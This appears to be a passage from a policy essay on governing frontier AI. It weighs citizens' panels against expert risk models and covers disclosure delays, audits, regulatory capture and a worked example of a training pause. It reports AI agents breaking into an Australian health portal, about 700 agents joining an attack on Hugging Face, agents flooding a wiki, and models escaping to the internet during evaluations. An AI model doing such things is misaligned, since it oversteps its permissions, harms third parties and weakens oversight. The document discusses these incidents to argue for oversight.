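Preventing anyone from closing off the choice would require an authority strong enough to stop every laboratory and state from acting early, and later people might be unable to undo that authority. The long reflection would also deprive living people of any benefits it delayed. At some point one generation would end it and choose for all later generations, so the exclusion argument would apply to that generation too.

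Ord's proposal is for a time after the main dangers have passed, so it does not show that a pause in 2027 is right, but it does suggest a narrower job for a proxy on a panel. The proxy can ask what each option would make impossible for people in 2126 and whether they could reverse it, without having to guess what they will enjoy. Stirling suggests the question about reversibility for choices made in ignorance. Living people can answer some of these questions from evidence, and can criticise a proxy who answers them badly.

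## Speed, secrecy and capture

A panel that must judge which choices later generations could reverse needs time to deliberate, evidence of what AI systems are doing, and organizers with no stake in its answer. Critics of public participation doubt that a panel on frontier AI can have all three. Models may change faster than people can discuss them, developers keep much of the evidence private, and whoever pays for a deliberation may steer it. Forecasters and modelers face versions of the same objections, so for each objection the adviser should ask whether they would do any better than a panel.

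### Six months for 23 recommendations

In the autumn of 2026 the European Commission held a citizens' panel on democratic resilience, with AI among its topics. According to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026), recruiters knocked on doors in 150 randomly chosen places between 22 May and 7 June. The members met for one weekend each in September, October (online) and November. The Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reported that about 150 people produced 23 recommendations.

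AI moves on a different calendar. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months, or 122 days. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar pace, 4.2 months, for a stricter version in which the model must succeed 80% of the time, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). If the trend holds, the time horizon grows during a deliberation as follows:

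First session to last, 65 days: 2^(65/122) = 1.4 times  
Start of recruitment to last session, 184 days: 2^(184/122) = 2.8 times

If the best model could handle 16-hour tasks when recruitment began, its successors would handle 45-hour tasks by the final session. The comparison is rough, because METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

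How much this matters depends on what the panel recommends. A proposal to license any model that can work alone for two days might be out of date by the time a minister read it. But it would still make sense to bar companies from training a more capable model until they can keep their current one inside its test environment, however long models could work alone by then. Organisers can therefore help a panel's recommendations stay relevant by asking members to set limits on outcomes and leaving specialists to work out which models exceed them.

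Members first met after 119 of the 184 days had passed, and they spent nine days in session. A standing panel, with members already recruited and briefed, could avoid most of that delay. The Commission has experience to build on, since The Brussels Times' *EU randomly recruits 150 citizens to shape crisis preparedness* (2026) described another panel that year as the eighth since 2022. But squeezing the nine days into one stretch would be a mistake. People with jobs and children would drop out, and members would lose the weeks between sessions in which they can read, talk to friends and change their minds.

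Another remedy is to plan the response before an emergency. Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for a set of imagined scenarios. In one scenario, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, leaving it unclear how dangerous the model is. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Organisations could post bonds that they would lose if a trigger was met and they did nothing. A citizens' panel could review the plans months ahead and say which responses it would accept.

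Triggers can be wrong, though. Suppose a serious loss of control begins in 1% of months, and a trigger goes off in 90% of those months and in 5% of the others. When it goes off, the chance that the danger is real is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%

About 85% of the alarms would be false, and Mengesha warns that false alarms destroy credibility and create pressure to relax the rules. The agreed response should therefore be easy to reverse, such as a 30-day halt. A year-long pause would need better evidence than a single alarm.

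### How fast Australia's parliament moved

Australia tested how quickly a public process on AI can work. In August 2026 its parliament set up a committee of 12 members from both houses. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the government's support for the opposition's idea.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the committee began |
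|---|---|---|
| Parliament sets up the committee | 20 August | 0 |
| Public submissions close | 14 September | 25 |
| Committee sends early advice to the prime minister | 12 October | 53 |
| Government promises binding rules for frontier AI | 10 November | 82 |
| Committee publishes its final report | Late November | Just under 100 |

The early letter made much of this speed possible. The committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair asked for independent safety audits, expert access to company systems and deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays an ABC News report. The government could act on these requests while the committee was still working on its other subjects. The final report, which also explains how the audits might work, makes 46 recommendations, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026),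 a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

A previous inquiry had been much slower. The Senate set up a committee on AI in March 2024 and received its final report that November, but the Australian Government (2026) did not table a response until 1 April 2026. Most of those two years passed after the committee had finished, so faster deliberation would have made little difference.

Unusual circumstances helped the 2026 inquiry. The two main parties already agreed that parliament should look into AI, and in late September, while the inquiry was under way, the prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. The government's promise is also some way from being law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation, starting date or threshold for deciding which companies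 the rules would cover.

The speed also had a drawback. In its online petition *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), the campaign group GetUp complained that the public had only 16 working days to respond to 14 terms of reference, and said it suspected that the main parties had already settled the findings. The petition offers no evidence for this suspicion, and the final report did include a dissent by Senator Pocock, who wanted no changes to copyright law for three years. But a short deadline favours organisations that employ people to write submissions. The committee's members, who were elected politicians, heard from artists and companies but did not ask a random group of citizens to weigh the evidence, which would have taken longer.

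A permanent body would not have to start from nothing each time. Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* shows that an earlier committee had already asked for a statutory committee on AI to provide continuous oversight. A March release on Medianet (2025) quoted that committee's concern that AI would outpace the government's ability to govern it "in the very near future". Twenty months later, the 2026 committee was still calling for a standing committee.

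### Forecasts go out of date too

Expert judgement takes time to collect. The Delphi study of 272 experts ran from September to November 2025, and the European panel's three sessions a year later took about as long. The 2022 forecasting tournament lasted four months, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The cybercrime model led by SaferAI covered the best AI systems of October 2025. In the 13 months to November 2026, time horizons would have grown about ninefold if they had doubled every four months.

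Models are easier to update, however. Once analysts have built a network that links benchmark scores to expected damage, they can enter a new score in minutes, while a panel needs weeks to reconvene. But the links still come from experts who had older systems in mind, so a quick recalculation can look more current than it is. The speed objection is therefore stronger against panels when the question is what AI can do now, but weak when the question is how much risk people will accept. A minister can compare this month's estimates with the risk limit a panel set last spring, but last spring's estimates may be useless.

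### An 84-day silence

People outside an AI company can test the models it releases and read what it chooses to publish. They usually can't see its unreleased models, its training runs, or the records of what its agents did. The breach that the Australian prime minister revealed is an example of this.

In June 2026, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It read some of the portal's internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

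| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 85 |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes reports on six other cases of misbehaviour | 90 |
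| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 93 |
| Late September | The prime minister tells the public | About 97 |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and texts | 158 |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach. Parliament's new committee and the government took 82 days to go from an initial agreement to a promise of binding rules. At a hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

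A rule requiring immediate reports would have removed at most 29 of the 84 days, because OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for the first 55. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Australia's security agencies had not noticed it either, and officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is hiding an incident or has not looked for it.

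OpenAI left the case out of its September reports because it puts cases affecting other organisations on what it calls its "Slow Track", which allows more time for security reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it could help other attackers. That is a good reason to delay the technical details, but it does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

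Outsiders sometimes uncover incidents themselves. In September a group of researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that hardly anyone had edited for a decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

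The researchers could do this only because the agents had written on a public website. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's own network, outsiders have no edit history to read. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported that Anthropic told the Australian committee it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches. That may well be true, but the committee could not check it.

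### Briefings, powers and audits

Organisers can brief a panel in confidence. American federal grand juries show that ordinary people can handle secret evidence. Between 16 and 23 people, drawn by lot, hear a prosecutor's case behind closed doors and decide whether to charge someone with a serious crime. They seldom refuse to charge, partly because the prosecutor chooses most of what they hear. A panel on frontier AI would face the same danger if only people working for the developers could brief it. It would also have to ask the public to trust its conclusions without being able to explain the grounds for them.

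Larger groups are more likely to leak secrets. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 5% for five experts and 78% for a panel of 150. The panel could choose ten members by lot to see the sensitive material and answer the others' questions in general terms, which would cut the chance to about 10%.

Parliaments can demand information in public, but they can't compel someone who stays abroad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before an Australian committee in Sydney. The Australian government was also guarded. The emails about the Medicare breach came out after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that ministers published the 18 recommendations from their rapid review but withheld the full review, apparently on national security grounds.

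Companies may report more if a report can't be used to punish them. The committee recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on information a company must hand over, while still letting them investigate independently and penalise what they found. This trades some accountability for earlier warnings. Clear deadlines would help too. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing a possible international emergency. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours, which was faster than it had moved in June.

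Audits go further because auditors don't have to wait for the company to report. The Australian committee wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", which Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give. If a company keeps a billion transcripts and 20 of them record a breach, evaluators who read a million at random would have only a 2% chance of seeing one, and they would have to read 34 million for a 50% chance. They therefore need to be able to search all the records and question the staff who know where to look.

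Australia would need enough people able to do this work. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the government's proposals, "Where are those people in the plan?" Outside testing can also cause incidents. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations by third parties, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

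### Modelers work from the same records

An outside modeler depends on company disclosures as much as a panel does. On 1 August 2026, a forecaster asked whether an AI agent had ever broken into an Australian government system would have confidently answered no and been wrong. Disclosure delays also lower incident counts. If incidents happen at a steady rate and each becomes public after 84 days, an analyst who counts those from the past 182 days will find only the ones from the first 98 days, or 54% of the total. The adviser should treat any published rate of AI incidents as a lower limit.

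Some modelers get better inputs by working for a developer or signing a confidentiality agreement, but a minister then receives an estimate that outsiders cannot audit. Sensitivity auditing requires outsiders to see how a model works, so secrecy removes one of the few checks available on an extinction estimate.

Secrecy weakens the risk estimates in both approaches, but it affects modeling more because a model contains little besides such estimates. Panels have more trouble than modelers do keeping what they learn confidential, but their members can decide what chance of a million deaths is tolerable without knowing how a particular safeguard failed.

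### Who benefits from weak rules

Capture occurs when a process meant to serve the public comes to serve the party it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the American board that regulated airlines, which had not allowed any new major carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938.

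Stigler explains regulatory capture by how costs and benefits are spread. Suppose a weak safety rule saves each of five AI developers €1 billion and exposes each of 400 million people to expected harm worth €12.50. The total gain and total loss are both €5 billion. Each company has good reason to spend millions defending the rule, but hardly anyone will write to a legislator over €12.50. Mengesha makes a similar point about preparing for AI emergencies, which would benefit almost everyone a little and cost a few companies a lot.

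The Australian government had reason to regulate AI companies lightly, because it wanted American ones to invest. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) notes that OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney. The government still promised binding rules, and OpenAI said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. On Stigler's account, a company's support for regulation proves little, since large companies can often afford rules that smaller rivals can't. The adviser will learn more from the details the government has yet to settle, such as which companies the rules cover and how large the penalties are.

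Participation is also open to capture. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former US housing department official, ranked participation on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. On the middle rungs, which she called tokenism, people are heard but can't make anyone act on what they say. The table applies five of the rungs to AI.

| Rung | What citizens can do | Example |
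|---|---|---|
| Informing | Learn what others have decided | A developer publishes its safety framework |
| Consultation | Give opinions, which others may ignore | OpenAI's 2025 survey on how its models should behave |
| Placation | Advise from a formal seat, while others decide | The European panel |
| Delegated power | Make some decisions themselves | Frazier's proposed council, which would choose model constitutions |
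| Citizen control | Run the whole programme | No example in frontier AI |

Company-funded exercises mostly fall on the lower half of the ladder, because the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Participants may have answered honestly and learned a lot, but a company can still use the exercise to suggest that the public approves of its plans as a whole.

Public money doesn't remove the problem. Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* lists the Commission as the customer for the panel, which the firm designed and ran with a German partner, Ifok. A firm that hopes to win the next contract has some reason to avoid displeasing its client. The panel's members seem to have been alert to this sort of problem, since one of the four priorities from their first session was that institutions and politicians should keep their commitments.

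A lottery does protect the members themselves, because nobody knows the names of all 150 until a few weeks before the first meeting. Lobbyists can spend years befriending a regulator, who may later want a job in the industry, but they don't have that time with the members. They have to influence the organisers, the briefing papers and the question put to the members instead, so safeguards should concentrate there. An organiser could take money from several funders with opposing interests and publish every change a funder requests.

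A standing panel would save time, but it would also be easier to capture, because its members would serve long enough for lobbyists to get to know them. Mengesha suggests rotating the members of the technical panel that would choose the scenarios for the register. Citizens could rotate too. If 50 of a panel's 150 members were replaced every four months, nobody would serve for more than a year, and two-thirds of the panel would always have some experience.

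### Evaluators and the thresholds they apply

Companies have accepted outside evaluators more readily than other remedies for secrecy, but outside evaluation raises its own capture problem. An evaluator with full access may correctly report that a company has followed its safety framework, but the company wrote that framework. This is one reason Landemore and Tang also want an independent assembly.

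According to Mengesha, Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is partly reasonable, since one company's caution may achieve little if a rival has already released something as dangerous. But it means the least careful developer can loosen the standard an evaluator applies to a more careful one.

Companies can limit even honest evaluators by choosing what they see. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They were not lenient with the company, and METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had set the terms. The review covered roughly one week and left out a separate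 compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It also did not reveal the posts on the German wiki, which researchers who had no agreement with OpenAI brought to light.

Australia's plan would separate these roles. Its AI Safety Institute would assess the models, a new regulator would enforce the rules, and the standards would be based on legislation. The evaluators would answer to the government, which would have to fund them. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposed a 2.5% levy on AI companies and data centres to fund public computing. A similar levy could fund evaluators without letting any company choose its own. The adviser could also ask a citizens' panel to approve the thresholds, since how much danger should stop a training run is a value judgement.

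### A small world of forecasters

Capture in expert modeling is less visible because forecasters don't regulate anyone. The concern is that a few funders with similar views pay for most of the research. Cremer and Kemp found that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk, and more than $14 million to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. It also employed Carlsmith when he wrote his six-step estimate, and it has funded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist, by which they mean, following Landemore, that its members influence decisions and do not resemble a random sample of the population.

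None of this shows that the estimates are wrong. Research on neglected dangers has to get its money somewhere, and the tournament published results that should have made worried experts uncomfortable. The more serious problem is that people who read the same papers and go to the same conferences tend to make the same mistakes. If n equally uncertain estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ between any two, their average is only as reliable as

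n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to 3.3. With 1,000 forecasters it is still 3.3, so inviting more people from the same circle adds almost nothing.

The formula applies equally to a panel of 150 strangers if they all learn about AI from one briefing pack. But organisers can commission several packs from people who disagree, whereas forecasters bring years of shared reading with them. The capture objection is therefore stronger against modeling when it concerns funding and social ties. But a sponsor can present a panel's report as public consent, which nobody would claim for a probability estimate, and in that respect the objection is stronger against participation.

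The adviser can reduce the correlation by paying for estimates from people outside the field, such as insurers, nuclear safety engineers and epidemiologists, and by asking each of them for a figure before they see anyone else's. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament came closest to this, and they were far less worried than the AI experts.

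## Combining models with deliberation

An adviser who has collected independent estimates and protected a panel from its sponsors still has to combine the estimates with the panel's deliberation. Officials usually finish the model first and then explain it to the public, but by then the modelers have already chosen the options, harms and assumptions. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed an alternative, the analytic-deliberative process, in which analysis and discussion among affected parties shape each other in repeated rounds.

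### Starting from the decision

The committee began with the narrower job of improving "risk characterization", by which federal agencies meant translating a finished risk assessment into terms a decision maker could use. Stern and Fineberg (1996), in *Understanding Risk*, describe how the 17 members and their sponsors came to think that translation was only part of the problem, since a clear summary is little help if the analysts have studied the wrong question.

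The National Academies' opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, uses dioxin as an example. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished a $6 million reassessment of the chemical's health risks, particularly cancer. The 2,000-page reassessment drew on an estimated $1 billion of research but didn't settle the scientific dispute. The committee asked whether settling it would have helped much. Officials deciding whether to allow a waste incinerator have to consider many chemicals besides dioxin and many harms besides cancer. Neighbours may care more about whether their town already has more than its share of toxic sites.

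The planned repository for radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain raised the same difficulty. The government spent heavily on studying whether it would leak, but those studies couldn't answer opponents' questions. Opponents wanted to know why the country needed a permanent repository now, when the government's own regulator had judged surface storage safe enough well into the next century, and why it should go in a state with no nuclear power plants.

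The committee distinguished getting the science right from getting the right science. Even a perfectly accurate probability of extinction would not be the right science for a minister choosing between policies.

The committee therefore wanted the decision to determine the analysis, and the affected parties to help define the problem before analysts started work. The National Academies' *Principles for Risk Characterization* puts the burden of justification on anyone who wants to restrict participation. It gives three reasons for inviting people. Citizens have a right to take part in decisions that need their consent, they know things that specialists don't, and taking part may make them trust the result. An adviser is safer relying on the first two reasons, because an agency that cares only about trust may treat the discussion as publicity.

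### How analysis and deliberation take turns

The committee uses "analysis" to mean answering factual questions with methods that other experts could repeat. Deliberation covers discussion, reflection and persuasion. A negotiation over drinking water in the National Academies' *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization* shows how the two can alternate.

Chlorine kills microbes in water, but it also reacts with natural matter to form by-products that may be harmful. If suppliers use less chlorine, more microbes may survive. The EPA had to propose a limit on the by-products by June 1994 and expected someone to challenge any limit in court. In late 1992 it brought together 18 negotiators, including water suppliers, environmentalists and consumer groups, who met eight times by June 1993.

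The negotiators started by listing what a good rule had to do. It had to protect health, suit different kinds of water, treat communities fairly, be affordable and make sense to the public. They then asked a technical group to compare treatment methods. Three weeks later the group returned with 31 possible treatments, ten of which it had evaluated. When it reported the cost per household, the negotiators asked for the national cost, and the group replied that nobody could work that out without better information about untreated water across the country.

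This gap could have ended the talks, but the negotiators cut 16 options to three, had the group calculate the cost of each, and proposed provisional limits and a separate rule requiring large suppliers to collect the missing data. They agreed to negotiate again once they had it. Members who wanted stricter rules also insisted on very low draft limits for that second stage, to give the others a reason to come back.

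The committee drew up five tests of such a process. An adviser could apply them to a deliberation about a pause:

1. **The right science.** Do the analysts address what participants need to know, such as the effect of a pause?
2. **Science done right.** Are the data, methods and assumptions sound, and do the analysts state the uncertainty?
3. **The right participation.** Has the organiser left out anyone whose knowledge or interests matter?
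4. **Participation done right.** Do participants have the time, information and influence to change the analysis?
5. **An accurate, balanced and informative synthesis.** Does the final account cover what people know and where they disagree, and do the participants recognise their own views in it?

A process can pass some tests and fail others, and the dioxin reassessment might have passed the second while failing the first. The tests are also hard to score. In a later chapter of the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, the committee acknowledged that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples, and that parts of the process had no clear definition of success.

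### Matching the participants to the risk

Most decisions about risk don't need a public meeting. The National Academies' *Implementing the New Approach* suggests standard procedures for routine choices such as minor pollution permits, with a wider group reviewing the procedures from time to time. It calls for the broadest participation in unique decisions that affect a whole country or more, with Yucca Mountain as the model case. A pause in frontier training is clearly a decision of this kind. The committee didn't propose a standard method for matching the process to the decision because it thought too little was known to justify one.

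The German sociologist Ortwin Renn tried to supply one in a 2005 white paper for the International Risk Governance Council, a foundation in Switzerland. His framework begins with defining the problem. Scientists then assess the danger while social scientists study people's concerns about it. Officials judge whether the risk is tolerable, choose measures and monitor the results, and everyone involved communicates throughout. Renn matched who takes part to the reason a risk is hard to handle. Each row of the table adds participants to those in the row above.

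| Kind of risk | Who joins | What they discuss | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Agency staff and those directly involved | How to carry out a known remedy | Replacing a stolen password |
| Complex | Outside experts | What the evidence shows | Whether a model gives real help towards a weapon |
| Uncertain | Affected companies and groups | How cautious to be | How much proof of safety a training run needs |
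| Ambiguous | The public | Which values should count | How much risk of extinction is acceptable |

The rows resemble Stirling's conditions, but an organiser can also use them to decide whom to invite. High stakes alone would bring in the public under the 1993 diagram of post-normal science, but they don't under Renn's scheme, so a lay panel doesn't have to debate every technical detail behind a pause.

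As with that diagram, someone still has to sort the questions. Renn suggested that assessors, officials and leading stakeholders do it together before the assessment begins. This helps, but the stakeholders already involved then decide whether the public can take part. A member of the public should be able to ask for a question to move down the table.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Averaging can hide disagreements even in a well-chosen group. Stirling developed multicriteria mapping to prevent this. In a late-1990s pilot on ways of growing oilseed rape, he and the biologist Sue Mayer interviewed 12 people from different sides of Britain's dispute over GM crops. The participants all appraised the same basic options, but each could add others and choose the criteria. They scored every option twice, once under optimistic assumptions and once under pessimistic ones, explained their scores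 and weighted the criteria. Stirling and Mayer then compared each person's results side by side.

Suppose a participant in a mapping about AI gives safety 70% of the weight and cost 30%. She compares a pause in training with a rule that lets it continue under strict conditions.

| | Safety score | Cost score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 40 to 80 | 20 to 30 | 34 to 65 |
| Conditions | 50 to 60 | 60 to 70 | 53 to 63 |

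An analyst who reported only the midpoints, 49.5 and 58, would say that she prefers the conditions. But she thinks a pause could turn out either much worse or slightly better, and the minister most needs to read her reasons for the 40 and the 80.

Sometimes people agree once they have seen one another's weights. In the late 1980s the Florida Power Corporation was choosing a site for a coal-fired power station. Its staff and an outside group of eight people, including environmentalists, officials and academics, separately weighted the criteria. The company gave disruption of wetlands 54 points out of roughly 100, and the outsiders gave it 15. After reading the outsiders' reasons, the company lowered its figure to 14. The outsiders also added a criterion favouring land near existing development, because they feared that a remote plant would encourage sprawl. The two groups then ranked 172 areas.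 The company selected 57 and the outsiders 59, and 55 of these were the same.

The company had chosen the outsiders, so this agreement doesn't show that its neighbours would have agreed too. The company's method was meant to choose one site, whereas Stirling's mapping was meant to show policymakers how much a conclusion depended on whom they asked. An adviser can use mapping first and then look for common ground, as long as the original scores stay in the record.

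### Thirty-five people and the chemical weapons

The destruction of the American chemical weapons stockpile was a larger test of combining experts with affected communities. The United States held about 30,000 tons of nerve and blister agents at eight mainland sites and Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, according to Smithson and Lenihan's *The Destruction of Weapons Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Army planned to burn them. Experts had supported that choice, according to the National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies for the Destruction of Chemical Agents and Munitions* (1993), but people living near the depot in Kentucky opposed an incinerator.

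The National Academies' *Alternative Technologies for Demilitarization of Assembled Chemical Weapons* recounts that in 1996 Congress told the Defense Department to assess alternatives to incinerating the weapons. Congress also blocked money for incinerators at Richmond, Kentucky, and Pueblo, Colorado, until the department had demonstrated other methods and reported the results. According to the National Academies, the department asked the Keystone Center, a non-profit that runs negotiations, to convene 35 people with a stake in the issue to take part in every phase of the assessment. The group, which began meeting in 1997, included local residents, state regulators, tribal representatives, campaigners and military officials.

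The group helped write the criteria before the department judged any technology. Four members, with their own technical adviser, followed the confidential evaluation of companies' bids. Twelve companies or partnerships submitted proposals, and seven passed the first screening. The department demonstrated three technologies in 1999 and three more in 2000. It then chose neutralisation followed by a second treatment, for Colorado in 2002 and for Kentucky in 2003. Neutralisation breaks down the agent with water or a caustic solution.

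Both plants finished destroying their weapons in the summer of 2023. The last of the incinerators elsewhere had finished in January 2012, so the two communities lived with the weapons about 11 years longer. Funding cuts and redesigns by the Defense Department caused part of this delay, and nobody knows how long lawsuits would have delayed incinerators at the same two sites. People who had worked on destroying American and Russian weapons later wrote on The Trench, a website about chemical weapons, that the early lack of dialogue with local communities had done serious harm.

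The participants had two advantages that a panel on AI would lack. They all agreed that the weapons had to be destroyed and only had to settle how. Congress had also made sure that the Army could not build its preferred plants while they talked. A panel on frontier training would need an interim rule to keep training from going ahead while it deliberated.

### Results that politicians set aside

California had no such law when it began a project in 1992 to rank environmental problems by risk. Under the original plan, three technical committees would rank the dangers to health, ecosystems and social welfare, and a wider meeting would then combine the lists. Critics objected that averages for the whole population hid which communities bore the most risk. The state added a committee on environmental justice, and fairness became one of the criteria.

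Each technical committee agreed on its ranking more readily than expected. But the project's advisory committee decided not to combine the lists, partly because some members thought the social rankings, which covered things like "peace of mind", were unscientific. Trade organisations complained to the press and the governor's office that the project gave weight to people's fears at the expense of science. According to the National Academies account, 1994 was also an election year. The state released the report without publicising it and apparently never used the rankings.

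A participant can also walk out. During the drinking-water negotiation, the representative of small, mostly rural suppliers left after the others rejected his proposals, and his group lobbied Congress instead. In 1994 the Senate adopted amendments that eased the burden on small suppliers, though the bill failed for unrelated reasons. A frontier developer with good lobbyists could do the same on a larger scale. The National Academies committee suggested, without choosing between them, that a government could declare in advance that it will be bound by the results, or keep the forum running to monitor how officials carry out the decision.

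### The pause, from question to decision

Supporters of post-normal science have often left the practical steps vague. *Post-normal pandemics*, by Waltner-Toews, Biggeri, Funtowicz, Ravetz and five others, called for an extended peer community to help govern the response to Covid-19, and a reader complained that it did not explain how this would work. The paper did offer one useful rule. When scientists disagree, a government should look for policies that work whichever scientists turn out to be right. The following example shows how a government might apply this rule to an AI pause, using invented figures except where noted.

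The minister gives the adviser five months. During that time, no developer may start a training run larger than any so far. An incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, shows why this limit is necessary. Officials there put off the definitive risk analysis until after test burns. Some neighbours feared that by then the owners would have spent too much for the government to refuse permission, and they distrusted the whole assessment.

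The minister has asked whether to pause AI training. A random panel of 100 people and a group of stakeholders spend the first weekend on that question. An engineer from a developer points out that a ban on training would not affect models already working inside the companies, and a security official asks what rivals abroad would do. By Sunday they have added two options to the original choice between a pause by one country and no new limits. The first is a pause that starts only when the main rivals join. The second is a containment rule, under which a developer may train a more capable model only after outside evaluators confirm that the developer can keep its current one inside a test environment.

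Participants also ask about disasters smaller than extinction, which the modelers had left out. The modelers don't have time to estimate all of them, so they list the missing ones beside the results. The National Academies committee recommended this because readers may otherwise assume that an unmentioned harm poses no risk.

Four groups supply the assumed figures, give a pedigree for each, and defend them in front of the panel. The two extinction risks are the medians from the 2022 tournament.

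| Group | Risk of extinction by 2100 | Share of that risk added by rivals catching up | Deaths from delaying AI by a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 3% | 2% | 5 million |
| Security officials | 3% | 12% | 5 million |
| Sceptical forecasters | 0.38% | 2% | 5 million |
| Patients' groups | 3% | 2% | 20 million |

All four accept, for now, that a year's pause would give safety research enough time to remove a tenth of the risk. They assume the containment rule would remove 4% of it and slow AI by a fifth as much as a pause, so that it has a fifth of the drawbacks. If rivals join a pause, none of them catches up. The modelers count the 8 billion people alive today. For a pause by one country, the safety researchers' figures give

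8 billion × 3% × (10% − 2%) − 5 million = 14.2 million lives saved

The modelers repeat the sum for each option and group. The table gives the expected lives saved, in millions, compared with no new limits.

| Option | Safety researchers | Security officials | Sceptical forecasters | Patients' groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by one country | +14.2 | −9.8 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Pause with rivals | +19.0 | +19.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
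| Containment rule | +7.6 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +4.6 |

A pause by one country holds up only under the safety researchers' assumptions. A joint pause holds up under three of the four sets of assumptions, but the government can't order its rivals to join. The containment rule holds up under all four. Mengesha and colleagues call a measure "no-regret" if it helps in every future and never backfires. When they rated 13 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, most of their decision rules produced nearly the same priority ranking. The pause is a harder case because the best option depends on which group's assumptions are used.

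Under the sceptics' assumptions, the rule comes out ahead by only 0.1 million lives. In a second round, a panel member therefore asks where the estimate that the rule removes 4% of the risk came from. The modelers work out how much of the risk the rule would have to remove to break even under each group's assumptions. The figure is 0.8% for the safety researchers, 2.1% for the patients' groups, 2.8% for the security officials and 3.7% for the sceptics. The panel then questions evaluators and staff from companies that AI agents have attacked. They think anything from 2% to 6% is plausible. At 2%, the rule comes out ahead only under the safety researchers' assumptions, so it's a less safe choice than the table suggested. The panel asks the government to publish the results of every containment test and to reconsider the rule if evaluators keep missing escapes.

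Another member, whom the organisers have appointed to represent future people, asks to see the table using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. On the safety researchers' figures, a pause by one country saves 24 trillion lives and the containment rule saves 11 trillion. On the security officials' figures, the same pause raises the risk slightly and loses 6 trillion lives, so using the larger count does not settle the dispute about rivals.

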